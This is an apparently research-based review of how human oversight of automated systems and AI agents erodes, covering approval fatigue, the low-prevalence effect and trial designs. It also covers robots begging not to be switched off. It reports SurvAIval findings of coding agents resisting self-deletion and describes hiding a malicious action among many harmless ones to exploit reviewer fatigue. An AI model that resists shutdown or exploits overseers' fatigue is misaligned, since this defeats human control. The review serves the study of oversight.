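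Experiencing automation failures during training may teach people to check more carefully, but perhaps only for the kind of failure they experienced. Reviewing earlier experiments from their laboratory, Manzey and colleagues report that between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and that people who had never experienced a failure had a stronger tendency to accept diagnoses without proper checks. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey let some of their 24 participants experience missed alarms during training and only told the others that failures might happen. Those who had experienced missed alarms watched more carefully for faults that the system had failed to announce, but they were no more careful about its diagnoses and accepted wrong ones as often as the others.

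*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is more pessimistic, arguing that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The results are compatible if "prevent" means "eliminate", since 2 of the 44 students who had already experienced a failure still followed the wrong advice. They also suggest that training for overseers of a coding agent would have to include the particular kinds of failure that matter. A developer who has caught the agent inventing a function name may be no more alert to a command that deletes the wrong folder.

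### When errors are rare

As AI improves, its errors become rarer, and people are worse at finding rare things. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues brought this to wide attention in 2005 with experiments on visual search, in which people look for a target among distractors, as airport screeners and radiologists do. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) write in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that lowering the share of images that contain a target can by itself raise the miss rate from 10% to 30% or 40%.

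Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition in which 1% to 30% of trials contained a target with one in which about half did. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one was higher by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while their sensitivity did not change reliably. Professional screeners and radiologists showed the effect about as strongly as novices. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) notes that drivers also become less likely to notice road hazards when hazards are rare.

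The formula for β* implies that overseers should raise their criterion when errors become rarer. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, an overseer with a d′ of 2.90 should raise c from 0 to 1.34 when the error prevalence drops from 50% to 2%. A larger increase would be erosion, but the meta-analysis cannot show whether people go that far because it expresses the shift relative to the differences between observers and not in units of c.

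In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff found that observers also respond faster when targets are rare, and that many of their misses are hasty responses that they can correct if given the chance. This resembles an overseer approving a prompt before reading it. A short delay before an approved command runs, with a button to cancel it, might recover some of these misses, but it wouldn't help developers who never recheck what they approved.

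The effect seems to be strongest for the rarest targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been less familiar or harder to see, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. In most of the experiments in the meta-analysis, targets appeared on 2% to 5% of trials. Few experiments tested rates below 1%, though a good AI agent's most harmful actions are presumably that rare.

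The effect may be smaller in real oversight. It was considerably larger in experiments that told people after every trial whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that repeatedly confirming that no target was present teaches people not to expect one, and that such experiments may overstate the effect for jobs with little feedback. Smaller studies also reported larger effects, a pattern that can arise when weak results go unpublished. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

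Without feedback, the criterion can also move the other way. In some classification tasks, people who see fewer examples of a category start to include borderline cases they would previously have excluded. A code reviewer whose agent has stopped making real mistakes might begin to reject changes over harmless matters of style. Nobody seems to have tested this in the oversight of agents, but such a shift would keep the override rate up while making the rejections less useful.

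### Trials with AI aids

Skilled people have shown the same weakness in recent experiments with AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images of tissue. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate shown. Half of the images in each round had a time limit.

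The AI improved performance overall. But experts who had been right on their own switched to a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice, at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, though it made the resulting errors larger. The design is persuasive because each expert's earlier answer shows that they could get the image right. In most other studies, a missed error could just mean that the case was too hard.

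In their final estimates, the experts gave the AI's prediction almost as much weight as their own first judgment. Someone who began at 40% and saw a prediction of 60% would typically end up near 50%. Averaging two independent estimates of similar quality is usually sensible, so this is not necessarily a bias. It becomes harmful when the AI is wrong and the expert had good reason to know it. Pathologists relied on the AI less if they were more experienced or had been more confident when working alone.

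The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomized trial in which 2,784 people checked annotations suggested by an AI. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, and when they held favorable views of AI.

Neither trial was designed to show how behavior changes with long exposure. The pathologists used the AI in only one round, and that round always came second, so any benefit from having done the task before cannot be separated from the benefit of the AI.

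### Separating the effects of exposure

This gap is common. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithms that assist human decisions, more than half of them in medicine. Only 51 dealt in any way with the possibility that people's behavior changes as they get used to the algorithm.

They propose measuring four effects. Let Y be the average quality of decisions at some point in a trial, for example the share that are correct. The effects compare Y for people with different histories of using the aid:

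Immediate effect: δ = Y(aided for the first time now) − Y(never aided)

Habituation effect: Δ = Y(always aided) − Y(aided for the first time now)

Global effect: τ = Y(always aided) − Y(never aided) = δ + Δ

Skilling effect: λ = Y(aided until now, then unaided) − Y(never aided)

"Habituation" here means any effect of repeated use on people's decisions with the aid, including both a weakening response to a repeated signal and learning to use the aid well.

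To estimate all four, Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" design. It randomly assigns some people to use the aid throughout and others never to use it. The rest either gain or lose the aid at staggered times. The table shows a three-week version with invented results for code reviewers whose aid is a program that marks suspicious changes.

| Group | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Correct decisions in week 3 |
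|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never aided | No aid | No aid | No aid | 70% |
| Always aided | Aid | Aid | Aid | 76% |
| Starts in week 3 | No aid | No aid | Aid | 82% |
| Stops in week 3 | Aid | Aid | No aid | 64% |
| Starts in week 2 | No aid | Aid | Aid | Not needed for week 3 |
| Stops in week 2 | Aid | No aid | No aid | Not needed for week 3 |

In week 3, the immediate effect is 82 − 70, or +12 points, and the habituation effect is 76 − 82, or −6, which gives a global effect of +6. Researchers running a conventional trial with only the first two groups would measure those 6 points and conclude that the aid works. They would not see that repeated use had halved the benefit, or that reviewers who lose the aid do worse than if they had never had it (a skilling effect of −6).

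The design also separates the effect of exposure from everything else that changes with time. Suppose the aid's global effect was 10 points in week 1 and has fallen to 6 by week 3. People who first use the aid in week 3 gain 12 points, perhaps because the code has become harder to review alone. Exposure has therefore reduced the effect by 6 points, but the other changes added 2, so the global effect fell by only 4.

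A negative habituation effect is the closest match to erosion, but Wang and Baiocchi point out that the benefit can shrink either because people follow the aid too readily or because they have begun to ignore it. They recommend interviews to find out which. Erosion can also occur when the effect is positive. Suppose an aid is right 90% of the time, and new users decide correctly in 90% of the cases where it is right and 60% of those where it is wrong, for an overall accuracy of 87%. After months of use, they agree with the aid almost automatically, and decide correctly in 98% of the cases where it is right but only 20% of those where it is wrong. Their overall accuracy has risen to 90.2%, a habituation effect of about +3 points, but they catch only a third as many of the aid's errors as before. Anyone using the method to study oversight would have to calculate the effects separately for the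 cases where the AI is wrong.

### Why randomizing each decision misleads

Many trials instead randomize each decision, so that a clinician sees the aid for some patients and not for others. This is efficient because each clinician serves as their own comparison, and it works well if the aid doesn't change their behavior over time. If it does, the aided decisions come from clinicians who have had the aid only about half the time, so they have adapted to it less than they would in a workplace where it was always on. The unaided decisions are also a poor baseline if the clinicians have already lost some skill.

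Wang and Baiocchi work out the size of the error for a simple model of growing automation bias, in which people agree with the aid more often the more they have recently used it and lose no skill. If p is now the share of decisions with the aid, μ the share of its recommendations that are right, and β the rise in the rate of agreement that full exposure eventually produces, the bias in a long trial approaches:

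bias = −(1 − p)(2μ − 1)β

With p at 50%, μ at 90% and β at 20 percentage points, the trial understates the global effect on accuracy by 8 points. Continuous use would raise agreement by 20 points and accuracy by 16, but people who see the aid half the time adapt only half as much. The trial also understates how much oversight has weakened, because the extra accuracy comes from following the aid more, including when it is wrong.

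A trial that randomizes each decision overstates the aid's benefit if people tire of false alerts and start to ignore good advice, and understates it if they learn when to trust the aid. Running the trial longer does not reduce this bias, because in all three models it grows toward its limit over time.

The stepped design requires a larger trial. In simulations of growing automation bias where adaptation was strong, it needed more than about 175 participants to estimate the global effect with a smaller typical error than a trial that randomizes each decision. It needed more than 833 when adaptation was half as strong and 3,678 when it was weaker still. By comparison, the 1992 flight simulator experiment had 24 participants and the pathology study had 28. However, a trial that randomizes each decision cannot estimate the habituation or skilling effect without strong assumptions about how people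 adapt.

The design would fit AI agents even less well. Wang and Baiocchi assume that the algorithm stays fixed and gives a single recommendation, and that participants do not influence one another. Companies update coding agents often, the agents respond to what users ask, and developers on a team talk about them. Assigning whole teams to a schedule would address the influence of colleagues but would require many teams. Oversight may also lack a natural "unaided" condition, because without the agent there is nothing to oversee. Researchers could instead stagger when people begin supervising the agent, then give newcomers and veterans the same faulty actions to review.

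### Days, weeks and months

Some of the best evidence on repeated exposure concerns security warnings, the closest precursor to the permission prompt. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Anthony Vance and colleagues showed people warnings on five consecutive working days while recording their brain activity and eye movements. Attention to the warnings declined over the week but partly recovered between days. They then ran a three-week field test in which people installed apps on their own phones and saw warnings about the permissions the apps requested. People heeded these warnings less as the weeks passed.

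Compliance fell much less among participants who saw warnings whose appearance kept changing. Both groups had similar opportunities to learn how risky the apps were, so a difference in learning probably doesn't explain the gap. The comparison is therefore unusually good evidence of habituation, whereas the decline alone could be reasonable learning, since most of the apps may have been harmless. Because of the overnight recovery, a test given first thing in the morning may measure overseers at their most attentive.

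There is less evidence about lost skill. In the other experiment Parasuraman and colleagues reported in 1992, people switched between manual and automated control every ten minutes and performed about as well by hand afterward as before. Manzey and colleagues found a small disadvantage over a longer session. Students whose aid made repairs for them did not get better at managing faults by hand, while students who had done more of the work themselves did. In both experiments, people had only hours to lose a skill or fail to develop one.

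Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) cover a longer period in a clinical study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. The doctors they studied examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and worked at centers that had introduced an AI system that marks suspicious tissue on the screen. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients after its introduction than before. Wang and Baiocchi cite the study as a reason for concern about deskilling but call the evidence that deskilling occurs "nascent".

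The study was observational, and its comparison resembles the skilling effect without the group that never had the aid. In their notation, the change it measured is:

after − before = λ + change that would have happened without AI

The second term could include a different mix of patients, a heavier workload or new staff. If doctors used the AI for the patients they thought most likely to have adenomas, it would also include the resulting change in who was examined without the AI. Data from similar hospitals that had not adopted the AI would have helped to estimate this term, and randomly assigning hospitals different starting dates would have helped more. Until someone runs such a study, the decline is a reason to look for deskilling but doesn't reliably measure it.

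If the doctors did lose skill, that would be relevant to erosion through dependence. It would not mean they had become less willing to override an AI, because they had no AI to override in those examinations.

### Real stakes and the decision to shut down

The students in the Berlin experiments received €70 for taking part, and accepting a wrong diagnosis harmed no one. Such low stakes could make people more careless than they would be at work. They could also make people more willing to intervene, since rejecting the aid's advice did not delay a project or annoy a manager. It is therefore hard to say in which direction the laboratory figures are wrong.

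Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that automation bias and loss of skill usually develop over months or years, and that experiments have to compress this time into a few hours. The three-week test of phone warnings comes closer to everyday use, but an employee may supervise the same AI system for years.

None of these experiments measured whether people would shut down an automated system. Participants could correct a fault, reject a diagnosis, ignore an estimate or refuse a permission, and the system kept running after each of these actions. In the 1992 flight simulator, the experimenters, not the participants, turned the automation off. Shutting down a system in use usually means doing its job by hand, so a loss of skill would discourage shutdown more than any other intervention.

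## Experiments with people approving an AI agent's actions

In 2026, several research teams gave people an AI agent to supervise and recorded which of its actions or answers they let through. This task is much more like the work of the developer with two hundred prompts than like watching gauges in a flight simulator. Each experiment lasted a single sitting, so the results are about attention within a session and are only indirect evidence about change over months.

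### One dangerous command per session

The largest experiment comes from Anthropic, which hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work with a coding agent in a test environment. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but not that the experiment was about their approvals. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

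Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) stopped the command. Auto mode, a classifier that reviews the agent's actions instead of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The published figures give the full breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

As the software developer Simon Willison pointed out, auto mode would still have let 11% of the commands through. The testers would have been little help with those, since they stopped 5% of the commands that auto mode allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

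With this many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points either way. How well the figure describes developers at work is less clear. The testers were not working on their own code, and someone who thinks a command can only damage a disposable test system has little reason to stop it. In the formula for β*, their K/L was high, because a rejection delayed the session and an approval did them no harm. Knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more willing to reject commands. Their expertise is also uncertain, since Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in its text and "developers" in a chart caption.

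Anthropic published the result to justify making auto mode the default, and in March it had already named approval fatigue as a reason for the product. That is no reason to doubt the counts, but the comparison favors auto mode in two ways. Auto mode is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and "clearly dangerous" commands probably fit that description. Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate from the experiment for the testers or auto mode, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

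The testers probably read at least some of the prompts, because they stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Real users of the agent reject about 3% of permission prompts, and testers who rejected prompts at that rate without reading them would have stopped only about 3% of the dangerous commands.

### Does the fall from 17% to 5% show fatigue?

The testers' rate fell as sessions got longer, while auto mode's stayed flat. This contrast is the most direct experimental evidence of approval fatigue in people supervising an AI agent.

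Anthropic does not say how many testers saw the command early and how many saw it late, but the overall rate of 13.6% limits how large the late group can be. If no group's rate was above 17%, at most about 300 testers saw the command after 50 or more prompts, and 5% of 300 is 15 people. If the late group had only 40 members, 5% would be two people, and the group's true rate could be as high as 17%.

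A larger problem is that the figures compare different people, and Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the command's position. Suppose careful testers stop 17% of dangerous commands and hasty ones stop 5%, no matter how many prompts they have already answered. If the command appears after half an hour, the careful testers may have answered 20 prompts and the hasty ones 60. The results would look like Anthropic's even though nobody's behavior had changed.

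Experimenters could rule this out by randomly choosing the prompt number in advance and making every session long enough to reach it. Planting one command early and another late in each session would measure how each tester changes, but the first command might make testers more wary.

### When harmful requests are common

People stop far more of the harmful actions when these are frequent and reviewing actions is their only task. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 actions each, half of which violated the user's instructions. In one example, the user lets an agent send an auditor "summary totals only". The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv, which it has filled with raw invoice data.

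Each volunteer used one of four displays. The table gives the results, with d′ and c calculated from each group's combined decisions:

| What the prompt showed | Violations stopped | Harmless actions denied | d′ | c | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45% | 8% | 1.26 | 0.75 | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 57% | 10% | 1.45 | 0.56 | 23 s |
| Details, user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 68% | 13% | 1.60 | 0.35 | 39 s |
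| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequence | 76% | 14% | 1.77 | 0.19 | 33 s |

Volunteers with more information were better at telling violations from harmless actions and more willing to stop an action. Many of the misses with the short description are weak evidence about willingness to intervene, because nobody could tell from a file name that the file contained raw invoices. The last display's advantage over the log is uncertain because only 20 volunteers used each display.

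The people, the tasks and the dangerous actions all differed between this experiment (45%) and Anthropic's (13.6%), so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure fatigue. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare.

If approval prompts wear people down, showing fewer of them should help. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) partly tests this. 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions or publicly posting that the user was traveling.

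People who decided on all 18 actions blocked 59.6% of this overreach and approved 94.1% of the actions the task required. For another group, a model approved eight harmless actions and left ten for the person to decide. That group blocked 53.9% of the overreach, so fewer prompts did not lead to more blocking. However, 18 prompts in about 11 minutes may be too few to tire anyone.

A third group first wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They saw about 11 prompts on average, and the share of overreach they blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among the people who decided on everything. Most had chosen "ask", then approved two thirds of the overreach when the assistant asked. Perhaps writing rules made them feel protected, but the experiment did not test that. Yan also added people to this group after random assignment had ended.

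Participants may have welcomed some of the overreach they approved. Of the 34 people who decided on every action, 30 approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 approved the public post. Yan counts both as overreach, but an overseer may reasonably disagree with an experimenter about what the agent should have done. A hit rate counts every such disagreement as a missed error.

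### Hidden faults in finished code

Overseers often have to decide whether to accept an agent's finished work. *Looks Fine to Me* examined this decision, first through interviews with 12 regular users of generative AI. Some knew they were checking too little, which one called "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness, while others realized only afterward. Interviewees associated reduced checking with short prompts, skimmed summaries and watching videos while the agent worked. But a short prompt can also be an efficient one, so the researchers measured many possible signs of reduced checking together in an experiment.

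Thirty-six programmers each completed six Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed an automatic check, and in two it passed the check but contained a silent defect. Participants had been warned that passing the check did not guarantee correct code. In one of the tasks with a silent defect, the program had to total a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge with an equal refund would have exposed the error, because the total should be zero.

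Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%), ranging from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| Stage reached | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Received code with a silent defect | 71 |
| Did some checking beyond the required check | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
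| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two without going through all of these stages. In 39 of the 43 failures, the participant never recognized the defect. Most errors by the students in Manzey and colleagues' experiment were also failures of attention. In both experiments, few of the misses happened because participants openly refused to act on a problem they knew about. More may have happened because participants were unwilling to look harder, and one programmer said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort.

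Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had succeeded. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failures. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost one point higher on the task where they succeeded.

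A manager who treated keyboard activity in the logs as a sign of attention would also wrongly conclude that participants paid more attention when they missed the defect. Participants were not typing for 62% of the time on tasks where they fixed the defect and 43% of the time on tasks where they missed it, presumably because they were reading and thinking. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on the others, though part of the difference must be the time needed for the repair.

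Smart glasses recorded where participants looked, but gaze did not reliably indicate success either. Successful tasks involved fewer fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one point) per minute across all participants, but more among the 16 people who had one success and one failure. Heart and breathing measurements from a watch did not distinguish success from failure.

The detection rate rose from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three. Participants did extra checking equally often in both halves, but their checks were better targeted in the second. They saw their results after the first three tasks, and one participant said this made them suspect a trap. Anthropic's testers were not told that they had missed anything. This difference in feedback could help explain why performance rose in this experiment and apparently fell in Anthropic's.

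A visible failure may also restore attention, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people and conflicts with Manzey and colleagues' result, where students who had seen one early failure continued to check carefully through up to 20 correct diagnoses. The apparent rapid loss of vigilance is worth testing again before anyone plans around it.

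### A clearer display and misplaced confidence

Better displays might help people find such faults. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with an agent that operates a web browser and lists its steps. Each study involved 12 employees of a large technology firm.

In the first study, participants supervised three tasks at once. In one task, the agent had to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent guessed a child's ticket price it could not find, and only three participants noticed. One person saw that the agent was not using the official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it." This is closer to unwillingness to intervene than most of the misses in these experiments, because the person noticed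 a warning sign and chose not to act on it.

The second study compared three ways to summarize the agent's work. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, participants identified 39% of wrong answers. With a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they identified 65% but took longer. The tasks differed between displays, so the gap may partly reflect how difficult the tasks were. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. An agent that describes sensible steps can apparently get approval for a result those steps did not produce.

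For the third study, the researchers built a new display that linked requirements and assumptions to the evidence for them. Each participant judged four answers with the original display and four with the new one.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

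The difference in accuracy is two judgments out of 48. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the gain came from accepting two more correct answers with the new one. They also felt surer about the errors they missed with the new display. With only 12 participants, the time saving could be due to chance, and the evidence for the rise in confidence is only slightly stronger. Still, an organization that tracked its overseers' confidence might see it rise after a redesign even if they were catching no more errors.

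### How asking more often could lower safety

If people tire of prompts, an agent that asks for approval more often could end up less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a model of reviewer fatigue. It is a simulation with an assumed fatigue curve, not a human study. An automatic guard scores each action for risk, lets low-scoring actions go ahead and sends the rest to a person. The person catches every dangerous action up to a capacity of C reviews, then becomes less reliable. On review number ℓ, the chance of catching a dangerous action is:

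r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

If C is 25, reliability is 80% at the 35th review and 50% at the 50th. It reaches its minimum of 20% at the 65th.

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. The guard tends to give dangerous actions higher scores than safe ones, and the dangerous actions it sends to the person are spread evenly through the queue.

| Actions sent to the person | Dangerous actions among them | Average reliability | Dangerous actions the guard lets through | Dangerous actions the person approves | Total let through |
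|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 7 | 100% | 3 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 40 | 9 | 94% | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 60 | 10 | 79% | 0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 56% | 0 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Reviewing 40 actions is safer than reviewing 25, because the person sees more of the dangerous ones. Beyond 40, almost all the additional actions are harmless, and reviewing them uses up attention the person needs for the dangerous ones. In Turan's simulation of 125 mostly difficult actions, the best policy for a reviewer with a capacity of 25 was to send the reviewer 64% of them. Under that policy, 42% of the dangerous actions still got through, compared with 57% when the person reviewed everything.

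An attacker could exploit the same effect by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. With a guard that sends on 88% of routine actions, 50 harmless actions give the attack a 40% chance of success. With a guard that sends on 26%, the attacker needs about 100 harmless actions before the chance rises above zero.

The argument holds only if the guard sorts actions better than chance. If the scores in the example were random, the 40 reviewed actions would include only about 4 dangerous ones, and the person would stop 3.8 of them. A person who reviewed all 100 would stop 5.6 dangerous actions, so more review would be safer despite the fatigue.

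The benefit of asking for approval less often also depends on the fatigue curve. Another simulation, *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), found that the ranking of approval policies changed with the assumed strength of fatigue. Anthropic's figures do not fit Turan's curve, because even the testers who saw the command early caught it less often than the model's minimum rate of 20%. If a person instead caught 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 reviews and 5% after that, sending 40 actions for approval in the example would stop about 1.5 of the 10 dangerous ones, and sending all 100 would stop about 1.1. Asking less often would still be slightly safer, but most of the dangerous actions would get through under either policy.

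Yan's comparison of 10 and 18 prompts is inconclusive because the model predicts little difference in results between such small numbers. A better test would randomly assign people to review a short or long set of actions, such as 40 or 200, with the same dangerous actions in both sets.

### From one session to several months

Fatigue within a session doesn't show that oversight erodes over months. Suppose a developer catches 17% of dangerous commands at the start of every day and 5% by the end, and these rates are the same in December as in January. The developer gets tired each day, but their oversight has not eroded over the year. In the experiment on security warnings, attention partly recovered between days, so this pattern is plausible.

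A growing workload can make daily fatigue look like long-term change. Suppose a developer answers 40 prompts a day in January and catches 17% of the bad actions. By December the developer answers 100 a day, still catching 17% in the first 50 but only 5% in the last 50 because of fatigue, so the average falls to 11%. This is a real problem, but reducing the number of prompts might solve it immediately. If the developer had instead formed a lasting habit of approving without reading, a lighter workload might not help.

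Daily fatigue could also turn into a lasting habit through learned carelessness, if people keep approving actions without reading them and see no harm result. A tired developer can make a lapse permanent more directly by clicking "don't ask again", which stops the agent from requesting that kind of permission.

The experiments provide little evidence on whether people become less vigilant as they use agents more. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people with more experience of AI agents were no better or worse at fixing silent defects, which is weak evidence against a large loss of vigilance with use. But the study had only 36 participants, and those who had used agents most may have differed in other ways. Yu and colleagues followed the same reviewers over months but could not rule out that the agents' code had improved.

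Repeating planted tests at the same points in the working day could separate daily fatigue from a more lasting change. Testers could place a dangerous command among a developer's first ten prompts on some days and after the fiftieth on others, then repeat this every few weeks with commands of similar difficulty. If the developer rejected fewer of the late commands than the early ones, that would point to daily fatigue. If the developer rejected fewer of the early commands from one month to the next, that would point to a more lasting change.

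## Persuasion, flattery and attachment

The agents in these experiments did nothing to discourage people from stopping them. But an AI system's output can also affect whether people stop it, for example when a robot pleads to stay on or a chatbot praises its user. Researchers have studied such effects mostly with robots and chatbots that nobody was supervising for safety, so few of the results are about intervention in the strict sense.

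### Switching off a robot

The most direct experiments have people turn off a machine that objects. In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007), people played the code-breaking game Mastermind for eight minutes with the iCat, a tabletop robot with a movable face. The robot suggested moves that were sensible for some participants and poor for others, and its manner was either polite or pushy. Participants were told that they would have to switch the robot off afterward, and that this would erase its memory and personality forever. When the experimenter told them to switch it off, the robot begged to stay on, and its speech slowed as the participant turned the dial.

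All 38 people in the analysis switched the robot off, but some took much longer than others:

| | Pushy robot | Polite robot |
|---|---|---|
| Poor suggestions | 11.8 s (11 people) | 17.7 s (11 people) |
| Sensible suggestions | 15.3 s (8 people) | 34.5 s (8 people) |

The longest average has a margin of error of about 19 seconds, and Bartneck and colleagues advise great care with the results. The recorded times ran from the instruction until the dial reached "off", so they included any time people spent listening to the robot. Because the robot begged in every condition, the experiment cannot show the effect of the begging.

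Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) added the missing comparison in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants*. Their 85 participants, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot. Nao joked and talked about itself with half of them and talked only about the task with the others. Participants then heard over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. For about half of each group, Nao cried out, "Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared of the dark.

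Of the 43 people who heard the plea, 13 (30%) left the robot on, compared with 1 of the 42 who did not hear it. The true rate after a plea could be from about 19% to 45%, but the difference between the groups is too large to be plausibly due to chance. A friendlier manner did not make people more likely to leave the robot on. The breakdown in The Register's *Uptight robots that suddenly beg to stay alive* (2018) implies that 5 of 21 people left the chatty robot on after its plea and 8 of 22 left the task-focused one on, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

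Among people who switched Nao off despite the plea, the average hesitation was 14.4 seconds with the task-focused robot and 6.2 seconds with the chatty one. Without a plea, the averages were 4 to 5 seconds. Timing began only after Nao had finished speaking. Bartneck and colleagues had found the opposite pattern, with longer delays for the more agreeable robot. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the sudden emotion clashed with people's impression of the robot as businesslike, so some of the delay may have been surprise. Hesitation is therefore an ambiguous sign of reluctance. Hesitation times also leave out the most reluctant people, who never switched the robot off.

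None of Bartneck and colleagues' 38 participants refused to switch the robot off, which would be almost impossible if 30% had been inclined to refuse. One likely reason the two studies' results differ is that Bartneck and colleagues told participants to switch the robot off, whereas Horstmann and colleagues gave them a choice. Three of the 14 people who left Nao on gave that choice as a reason. This explanation is only a guess, because the robots and their pleas also differed. If it is right, a rule such as "shut the system down if it contacts an unknown server" would protect overseers from pleas better than a general permission to use their judgment.

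Both experiments measured an actual intervention, which is rare in this literature. But neither robot had done anything wrong, so leaving it on was not a failure of oversight. To test whether a plea makes people tolerate danger, researchers would have to give participants a reason to switch the robot off.

Later studies have mostly examined variations of this question. *It was Tragic* (Oberlender and Erel, 2025) summarizes a 2024 study by Őrsi and colleagues in which people with positive attitudes toward robots were more likely to comply with a robot's request not to be turned off. This fits a result from the Nao experiment, where the plea did not affect how long people with strongly negative attitudes hesitated.

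Oberlender and Erel asked 40 students to sort screws while an industrial robot arm moved in ways that looked like interest. After about two minutes, the researcher asked each student to turn the arm off to prevent overheating, and the arm did not object. For half of the students, all the motors cut out at once and the arm collapsed. For the others, it slowly folded inward first. Seventeen of the 20 students who saw the sudden collapse described it in negative terms such as "dying", compared with 3 of the 20 who saw the arm fold.

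The study measured how people interpreted a shutdown, not whether they would carry one out, and it doesn't report refusals or hesitation times. A gentle shutdown might make the next one less unpleasant, but it might also make people more reluctant to intervene. Students rated the folding arm as more likable, lifelike and intelligent, and people in the iCat experiment took longer to turn off a robot that was agreeable and gave sensible suggestions.

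Each of these people switched off a robot only once. An overseer who heard the same plea at every shutdown might stop noticing it, as people do with security warnings, so in this case habituation could make intervention easier.

### Arguments from a language model

Unlike a scripted plea, a language model can answer objections and adapt its case to the person. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether people will shut down a language model that argues against being shut down. Recent research on shutdown has tested the models instead. In one scenario in *SurvAIval* (2026), a coding agent is asked to uninstall itself and delete its memory. The agent showed self-preserving behavior in 10% of runs, and in 54% when the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Across all the scenarios, when agents behaved this way, they most often cited what would happen to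 them (37%), followed by the task (30%) and other people (19%).

These figures are about models, not overseers, but they suggest the arguments overseers might hear. The loss of a clinic's notes is a better argument against deletion than fear of the dark. If the notes exist nowhere else, a sensible overseer would copy them before deleting anything. Overseers are sometimes right to be persuaded, so an experiment would have to include both dangerous and safe systems.

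Suppose overseers who hear no argument from the system shut down 80% of dangerous systems and 20% of safe ones, which gives a d′ of 1.68 and a c of 0. If an argument from the system lowers the shutdown rates to 50% and 5%, d′ barely changes (1.64) but c rises to 0.82, so the argument has made overseers more reluctant to shut systems down without making them better at telling dangerous systems from safe ones. If the argument lowers only the rate for safe systems, from 20% to 5%, d′ rises to 2.49, and the argument has improved their judgment.

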